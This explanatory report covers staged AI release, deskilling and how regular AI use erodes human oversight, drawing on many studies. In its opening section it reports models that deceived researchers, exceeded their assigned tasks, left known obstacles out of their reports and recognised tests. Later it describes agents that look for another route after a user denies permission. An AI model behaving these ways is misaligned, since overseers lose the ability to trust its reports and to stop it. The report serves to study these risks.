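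### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and had expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's milder description, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

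OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reviews its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This is similar to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The system card compares the new model with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be far better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but it is worse than the model customers already had.

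Resistance to jailbreaks had also weakened, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response. So a developer cannot assume that the next model will keep improvements learned from an earlier release, and has to repeat much of the testing each time.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading over time while the challenges get harder, so similar scores mean developers are falling behind. That argument depends partly on whether models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. If they do, monitored use becomes more valuable, because models are less likely to mistake it for a test. It also becomes riskier, because the bad behaviour happens in somebody's real work.

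### Reversible steps and missing comparisons

These cases support the main argument for releasing AI in stages. Real use of the long-running model exposed faults that tests had missed, and OpenAI could pause access because few people depended on the model. Developers can sometimes reverse even a general release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

Reversing a release gets harder as customers come to depend on it. With the drafting tool and the other tools, the contract team needs 72 hours a week instead of 160 to prepare 20 contracts. Suppose the company moves the other 88 hours to different work and the vendor then withdraws the model. In its remaining 72 hours, the team can prepare only nine contracts by hand. The vendor knows this, so it will hesitate to withdraw a model with a moderate fault, and customers may ask it not to.

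Competition pushes developers to shorten the stages, because each extra week costs them sales and gives rivals time to catch up. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that pressure affected the decision, and OpenAI did accept costly delays in August and September. But OpenAI alone decided how long each stage would last and which incidents were minor. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests giving part of this power to a neutral "staged release board", which would choose who gets early access. Testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and the board could pick users whose work the developer had not thought of.

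None of these cases compares staged release with immediate release. OpenAI compared a model before and after repairs, or a new model with an old one, but it could not release the same model both ways to see which did more harm. GPT-2 may have caused little trouble because OpenAI released it slowly, or because it was not very useful to criminals. A developer could make part of the missing comparison by choosing at random which firms get a new model first. Comparing early firms with late ones would show how the model affects mistakes, output and dependence inside a firm. It would show much less about attacks, because a criminal with early access can attack firms in both groups.

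## What regular AI use does to workers' skills

If the vendor withdrew its model, the contract team could prepare nine contracts a week by hand only if its staff still worked at their old pace of 8 hours per contract. After two years with the tool, they have hardly extracted a clause themselves, so they might need 10 hours per contract and finish only seven a week. This is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability a worker already had. Recent recruits have always had the tool and never developed the ability. Their problem is with *skill formation*, the process of gaining an ability in the first place.

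It is hard to tell from workers' performance with an AI tool whether their own skills have improved or declined. Suppose a junior lawyer finds 60 per cent of the important clauses in contracts on her own and 90 per cent with the tool. A year later she still finds 90 per cent with it. On her own she might now find 75 per cent, because she has studied the tool's results, or 45 per cent, because she no longer reads the contracts. Her firm's records would look the same in both cases until she had to work without the tool.

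### What usage records leave out

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls this problem the stock–formation gap. The stock is the expertise people already have, and formation is the growth of expertise they still lack. To measure formation, a researcher has to test people without the tool before and after a period of use, preferably after a delay and on new problems. If the scores are *K*₀ and *K*₁, the change in skill is

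Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀.

AI companies' records show what people asked for and what they got, but they don't directly measure workers' skills. For example, Anthropic found that people who have used Claude longer succeed more often, but they got those results with Claude, so the finding measures at most their skill at using AI. The records also may not distinguish an expert who can judge a draft from a beginner who can't, because both may type exactly the same request.

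The records also mostly cover skilled work. Fan matched Anthropic's usage data to the education required for 670 American occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12 to 13 per cent in occupations that need a degree and below 1 per cent in those that need little preparation. But someone in a skilled occupation may still be a beginner at a particular task, and the data don't show which users are beginners.

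An AI tool can improve workers' output while reducing how much they learn, because effort is part of how people learn. Practice often produces more lasting knowledge when it feels harder because people have to recall things and find their own mistakes. If a tool removes that effort, it may improve the draft a worker is writing now but make the next one they write without it worse.

### Learning a new programming library

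*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most cited experiment on this question. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

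The AI group scored about 50 per cent and the control group about 65. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives 67 per cent for the control group in the text of its summary, but the reported gap of 4.15 points fits 65 better.) If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77 per cent of those with it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. But this difference may understate the time saved, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task and nobody in the AI group did.

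The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to catch mistakes in AI-written code. Programmers in the control group, who worked without AI, ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably helped them learn. They did better at every level of experience, and more than half of all participants had been coding for at least seven years.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant:

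| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
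| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33 per cent. The twelve in the last three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the control group. Asking only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than handing everything to the AI. But people chose their own way of working, so it may not explain their scores. A programmer who already half understood the subject might ask about concepts, and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people.

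The experiment covered one afternoon of learning, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin also paid them a flat fee and asked them to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and study. Office workers with a deadline may face similar pressure.

Employers who want to test staff without AI may need to monitor them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings only lowered this to about 25 per cent, and the researchers ended up relying on screen recordings to check.

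### Puzzles, business problems and patents

Other trials have also retested people after removing the AI, with less uniform results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults put six objects in order using five logical clues. Participants worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that, on each request, revealed one object's correct position and deducted a fraction of a point. Participants were randomly assigned to a small deduction, a large deduction or no access to help.

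Between the first and last rounds, people without help improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help hinders learning, but the evidence is weak because even the largest gap would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. All three groups improved, so at worst the help slowed their learning.

People who spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help learned more, though this result was barely statistically significant. How often they asked did not predict how much they learned. An extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute round was associated with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers at the end. People again chose how long to try alone, so the more determined ones may simply have learned more. Wu and colleagues also used people's performance in the middle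 round to predict their performance in the last one. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for everyone else. An employer who judges trainees by their assisted work may likewise overestimate what they can do alone.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from a fictional boss and several sources of information, and asked for a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A random half were also given an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and 0.83 for people with more, closing about three quarters of the gap between them.

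Immediately after the task, everyone answered follow-up questions without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Much of the gap between more and less educated people returned. Heavy users of the assistant had produced good replies however little effort they made, but they did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task.

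The follow-up questions covered what had caused the problem in the email and what people remembered of the material. Someone who had read a good AI answer could do well on them without being any better at solving a new business problem. Cruces and colleagues therefore treat the questions as a check on whether people had merely delegated the task, not as a general test of skill formation. Their result is compatible with Shen and Tamkin's, because the programmers in that study had to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar code.

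The trial closest to the contract team's situation is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. Some juniors seem to have learned from using AI, while others seem to have had it do the work for them. A firm that looked only at the average would miss both effects.

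### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

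Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used the records of 19 doctors at four Polish centres to compare how often they found adenomas without AI before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. Given the sample sizes, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

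The study was retrospective and observational, as Zhou (2025) notes in a summary for gastroenterologists. The patients whom doctors examined without AI after the rollout may have differed from the earlier ones, and other changes at the centres that winter could have affected the result. The Polish researchers were surprised that the fall was larger where detection rates had started higher, but some of those high rates were probably partly luck and would have tended to fall even without AI.

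A Norwegian trial planned in advance did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

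| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their later figure of 36.3 per cent overstates any lasting gain, because the three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the gain almost disappeared. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

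We can compare the two studies using the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding a growth after AI divided by the odds before. The Polish fall corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73. The ratio for the experienced Norwegians was 0.93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one.

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one, because the Norwegians did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and the software helps a good deal with small growths. If doctors who are used to AI stop looking for the smallest growths, the Norwegian study would not have detected the change. The Polish doctors were also using AI regularly and sometimes had to work without it, while in Norway the AI was removed permanently and the doctors knew they were in a trial that would compare the phases. The decline in Poland might therefore be a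 lapse of attention that passes once doctors can no longer expect help. That would still matter to patients, but it would be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

How the less experienced Norwegian doctors' skills developed is less clear. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain from AI to persist, but it did not. Because no group trained entirely without AI, we can't tell whether the doctors would otherwise have improved. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

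Sánchez classes the evidence for deskilling as a "signal", a finding from weak study designs that deserves a proper test. Even if the Polish figure is right, using AI could be worthwhile. If the software raises the detection rate by 14 percentage points when it is on, and regular use lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, a clinic finds more growths overall as long as it uses AI in more than 30 per cent of examinations. However, the two figures come from different hospitals, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on the gain.

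### Years of practice, and contests without AI

In a longer study, covering 2018 to 2025, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for ratings. AI use there is unrestricted in practice. Some of these users also appear on the rosters of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

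Yao inferred AI use, which could not be observed directly, from a pattern in people's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. Among users who were not on the contest rosters, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference of roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. There was no clear link among users on the rosters. Recent ICPC entrants whose practice had shifted furthest towards the pattern were on higher-scoring teams, though this result is borderline (*p* = 0.055).

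In Yao's interpretation, people who let AI do their practice for them fail the qualifying rounds, and those who get through have used it to practise better. This fits the split among the patent lawyers. But good programmers also tend to solve problems at the first attempt, so among finalists the pattern may partly reflect skill. The shift towards first-attempt solutions also did not closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. In any case, the loss among other users is small, and much smaller than the gap on Shen and Tamkin's quiz.

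### A call centre that seems to have taught its staff

The strongest evidence that workers can learn from AI on the job comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies during conversations with customers, and the agents decided what to send.

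Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) estimated that novices and less skilled agents became 34 per cent more productive. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

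These figures measure performance with the tool. But the software sometimes broke down without warning, and during those outages agents still worked faster than they had before they first used it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* adds that they also outperformed agents who had never had it. The second comparison matters because people get quicker after some months in a job, with or without AI.

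An outage is a good test because neither the agents nor the researchers chose when it happened. But it is limited, because the agents had seen the AI's suggestions recently and were handling the usual range of customers. It doesn't show how much they would remember after a year without the suggestions, or how well they would handle an unfamiliar problem.

One likely reason these workers learned when Shen and Tamkin's programmers mostly did not is that the assistant had learned from the most successful conversations, and a support agent who sees the same good answer many times will remember it. Knowing the answer is a large part of a support agent's skill. A programmer who pastes in working code has an answer that will not fit the next program. The contract team's work includes both familiar questions and new problems. A junior lawyer could pick up the company's standard liability clause from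 the tool's drafts, but she would be less likely to learn from them how to spot an unusual risk in an old lease.

### Fewer beginners

People can also fail to acquire a skill because nobody hires them to do the work that would teach it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, tracked employment at Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11 per cent below its estimated pre-2023 trend, relative to similar firms that had not adopted AI.

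The whole gap came from adopting firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 per cent below trend. These firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. The number of workers who had joined within the past two years fell about 24 per cent below trend, and the fall was sharper among young graduates. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at adopting firms was 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations.

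Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. A firm that decides to grow with fewer people may adopt AI as part of the same plan. About half of the adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable, so some may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do later.

Economists disagree about how much AI has reduced young people's employment more widely. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs is 19 per cent below that of their peers. Such gaps are hard to interpret. In the Danish data, industries more exposed to AI lost jobs, but only about a quarter of the loss came through firms that had adopted it. Most of it arose because those industries contained more firms that were shrinking anyway. Attributing the whole difference between exposed and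 other industries to adoption would overstate its effect about fourfold.

Even a modest fall in hiring can have a large effect later. Suppose a group of law firms hires 100 junior lawyers a year, and 20 of them become capable senior reviewers after eight years. If the firms hire a quarter fewer, then eight years later they will have 15 new reviewers a year instead of 20. If the juniors also learn less on the job, so that only 15 per cent reach that level, the number falls to about 11. But if AI helped juniors gain expertise faster and raised the share to 27 per cent, the firms would again have about 20 new reviewers a year from the smaller intake.

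Workers who are hired may also get less practice. Yao cites Beane's research on robotic surgery, where the expert at the console controlled the operation and trainees had less to do. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to learn.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

The most useful trials assign people a way of using AI instead of letting them choose. Fan describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students given ordinary GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher than the control group on practice problems, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. Other students used a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They scored 127 per cent higher than the control group on practice problems and did not score detectably lower in the exam.

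AI can also judge people's own attempts. In a trial of 968 adults by Kumar and colleagues (2026), participants practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. Fan reports an improvement of 0.98 standard deviations. In a trial with 211 students by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. However, these students chose their own methods, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did, so the methods may not have caused the difference.

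So the best-supported advice is to attempt the work first and then ask the AI for a hint, an explanation or criticism. In the contract team, a junior lawyer could extract the clauses from one contract a week by hand before comparing her list with the tool's. Extraction takes 3 hours by hand and about 1 hour with the better model, so this would add about 2 hours a week. The team can spare that time while senior review is the bottleneck. Scoring her own lists would also let the firm measure how well she works without the tool, which it can't do from its usage records.

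It is unknown whether such habits produce experts, because none of the studies has followed people who began their careers with AI until they were senior enough to check the work of others. Most of the studies are short. Shen and Tamkin, Wu and colleagues, and Cruces and colleagues all tested people within about an hour of their using AI. Barcaui (2025), one of the randomised trials with a delayed test, tested students after 45 days and found that those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. The patent lawyers' trial lasted three months. The Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer but had no comparison group, and Yao's records cover eight years but do not show who used AI.

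## What regular AI use does to human oversight

*Oversight* is people's ability to notice, judge, stop and correct what an AI system does. It requires time to look at the output, attention, enough competence to recognise a mistake, information about what the system did, and the power to stop it. Competence alone is not enough, so a lawyer who can still recognise a bad clause may let one through. Months of good results can erode all five of these, even if nobody intends it.

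Review time is the easiest part of oversight to cut. If a senior lawyer approves 99 of 100 AI drafts unchanged, her manager has a reason to send her more, which leaves less time for each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes how short reviews can become even without AI. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt case in which the defendant never replied, although they have to verify over a dozen requirements in some 55 pages. Trained research assistants took 14 minutes. In an audit of 188 cases that the creditor had won, 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

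Users learn less about what agents are doing as the agents do more between checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative (some reports had both problems). A request to run "setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file.

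Competence may fall too if checkers stop doing the work themselves, though the evidence on that is mixed.

### When errors become rare

The contract team finishes about 1,000 contracts a year. If 1 draft in 10 contains a serious error, the senior lawyers see about two a week and learn what they look like. If 1 draft in 1,000 does, they see about one a year, and a lawyer who reviews a quarter of the contracts sees one about every four years.

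The rare error may also do more damage, because nobody downstream expects it. But it has to do much more damage before the better tool leaves the company worse off. Suppose the lawyers catch 90 of the 100 errors that the poor tool makes in a year, and each of the 10 they miss loses the company 10 hours, for a total of 100 hours. If they miss the good tool's only error, the company is worse off only if that error loses it more than 100 hours. So results can improve even when oversight gets worse, and the danger lies mainly in errors that are rare but very harmful.

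Checking less can even be the right decision. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example from an experiment with an AI reviewer of financial statements. Looking up one line takes 3 minutes, so checking a nine-line statement takes 27. A missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line therefore saves time only if more than 4.5 per cent (27/600) of drafts contain an error. If only 1 draft in 1,000 does, a missed error would have to waste more than 450 hours to justify checking every line. But a reviewer who stops checking can no longer tell whether the error rate is still 1 in 1,000, and a vendor can change the model overnight.

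People also overlook rare things when they are looking for them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of white blood cells. When 1 picture in 10 showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells. Adding reviewers didn't help, because when each person is slightly more likely to miss a cell than to find it, a majority vote does worse than one person alone. The students were not checking AI output and got no feedback during the main task, so the figure doesn't carry over to lawyers. But the experiment does suggest that encountering an error twice a week is good practice only if someone tells the reviewer which errors she missed.

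### From approving each step to watching

Coding agents give the clearest view of how users' checking changes with experience, because the software records it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

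One reading is that people oversee the agent less, because they stop checking every action and a four-percentage-point rise in interruptions hardly makes up for that. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes roughly this view, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. However, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so there may have been less to correct.

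Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that people change how they oversee the agent. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, also interprets the figures as a change in how people oversee agents.

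The data can't settle the matter because they don't include how many bad actions nobody stopped. An interruption isn't necessarily a caught mistake either. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more steering. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so people who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day and may have worked differently from the start.

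Both readings could be true of the same person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that those who watch an agent and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely. This would do little harm if watching caught the same mistakes. In software, watching might often catch them, because a programmer can run the code and see what breaks. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work. A lawyer watching an agent draft a contract, for example, may not notice that it left out a clause.

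Approving every step is a weak safeguard once it becomes a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which promotes the company's substitute for manual approval, reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous requests early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

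### Accepting a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite other evidence that it is wrong. In an older experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated only 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7 per cent when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Every reader started with 10 correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much these contributed to the later errors.

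Recent experiments with language models show the same tendency in reasoning and general knowledge. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and secretly varied whether an AI assistant answered correctly. People with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the pattern. On these figures, an assistant improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. A firm could therefore see better overall results while its staff catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

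People are also less willing to admit that they don't know something when they can consult AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In the second, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI consulted it less but still got only 17 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for those without it.

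Film trivia is very different from office work, and a firm would not keep an assistant that is nearly always wrong. The experiment isolates a danger but does not measure how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another experiment, in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work.

Experts doing their own jobs seem to resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed a correct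 judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7 per cent, and corrected a mistake 29 times. Time pressure made the errors from the bad changes larger, but did not make those changes more frequent. The 7 per cent understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

Evidence from real workplaces is thinner and somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. The doctors' notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot was usually right, the comparison would not have revealed a few copied mistakes. Stanford researchers studied conversations with Claude in a pilot programme run by Anthropic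 and found that people usually adapted its output instead of using it verbatim. People can still adapt a draft without checking it, as when a lawyer improves the wording of a clause that should not be there.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

How a tool presents its answer changes how well people check it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people judge whether claims were true when the AI was unsure. When people saw only the AI's search results and the evidence it had found, they were right 79.3 per cent of the time on claims the AI judged correctly, against 71.3 per cent without help. On claims the AI misjudged, this help did not make them less accurate. Displays that included the AI's verdict improved accuracy more when the verdict was right but reduced it when the verdict was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

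People who are shown a list of an AI's candidate answers often accept its suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw the two answers a model rated most likely on questions where it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

The contract team would probably learn most from the Los Angeles court project. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its recommendation. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster on the average requirement. Good oversight and speed can therefore go together. But the comparison group had no AI, so it is unclear how much of the gain came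 from the highlighted passages. The students also had more time than court staff do.

Another remedy is to make people question the AI's approach before they accept its work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people do writing tasks in which an AI first presented a plan. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental load, and combining the exercises seemed no better and perhaps worse. But participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a firm that relied on its staff's preference might choose the less effective one.

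### When stopping becomes expensive

A person can have the time, information and alertness to spot a problem and still be unable to stop the system, sometimes for technical reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to one file, but if she objected to the whole task, the agent may keep pursuing it after she has refused.

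More often the difficulty is that everyone's work has come to depend on the tool. Suppose a senior lawyer suspects that the contract team's tool has begun to misread liability clauses, and wants to switch it off for two weeks while the vendor investigates. In the first month of using the tool, this causes little disruption, because the staff who used to prepare contracts are still there. Two years later, the company has moved much of their time to other work, and the team can prepare only 9 of its usual 20 contracts a week by hand, so the pause leaves 22 unfinished. Senior review has no spare capacity at 20 contracts a week, so clearing the backlog after the tool returns takes 44 hours of overtime.

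Staff are only part of the reason the tool becomes hard to stop. By then, the contracts database may hold clause lists in the tool's format, with no notes on how anyone reached them, and the sales department may have promised suppliers an answer within days. The lawyer has to weigh an error she only suspects against a delay that is certain and that colleagues will blame her for. She still has the authority to stop the tool, but she needs much stronger evidence before she will do so.

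Dependence on software can also make rules harder to change. Worledge and colleagues cite Crootof's warning that courts relying on complicated software may find it harder to change how they interpret the law, because someone has to rebuild the software first. They call this technological lock-in and treat it as an open problem for their own assistant.

Interruptions happen, and the harm they do depends on what people can use instead. The call-centre agents whose AI assistant sometimes broke down could carry on because they had been answering customers themselves all along, and OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. An office that has handed over a whole step to AI has neither alternative unless it deliberately keeps one.

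*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do the task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. It also advises against letting people approve outputs they benefit from. In the contract team, the person who can pause the tool would therefore not be responsible for how many contracts the team prepares each week. A planned week without the tool would also let the team learn how many contracts it can really prepare by hand, instead of finding out during a breakdown.

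### Checks that can improve with use

Some kinds of oversight improve with experience, as long as somebody keeps records, but few people do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited what their agents had done.

A log lets a team focus its checking where errors are most common. Suppose that, out of 1,000 contracts, 100 are old leases with an error rate of 8 per cent and the rest have a rate of 0.2 per cent. The average is about 1 per cent, well below the 4.5 per cent at which full checking becomes worthwhile in *Counting the Bandages*. But on the same assumptions, checking all the old leases takes 45 hours and saves 80, while checking the other contracts takes 405 hours and saves 18. A team without a log would see only the average and might check nothing.

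Random sampling can show that errors have become common, but it is unlikely to catch a rare one. If the team thoroughly rechecks 50 of its 1,000 contracts, it has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the year's single error. If a new model raises the error rate to 1 in 20, however, a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one faulty contract.

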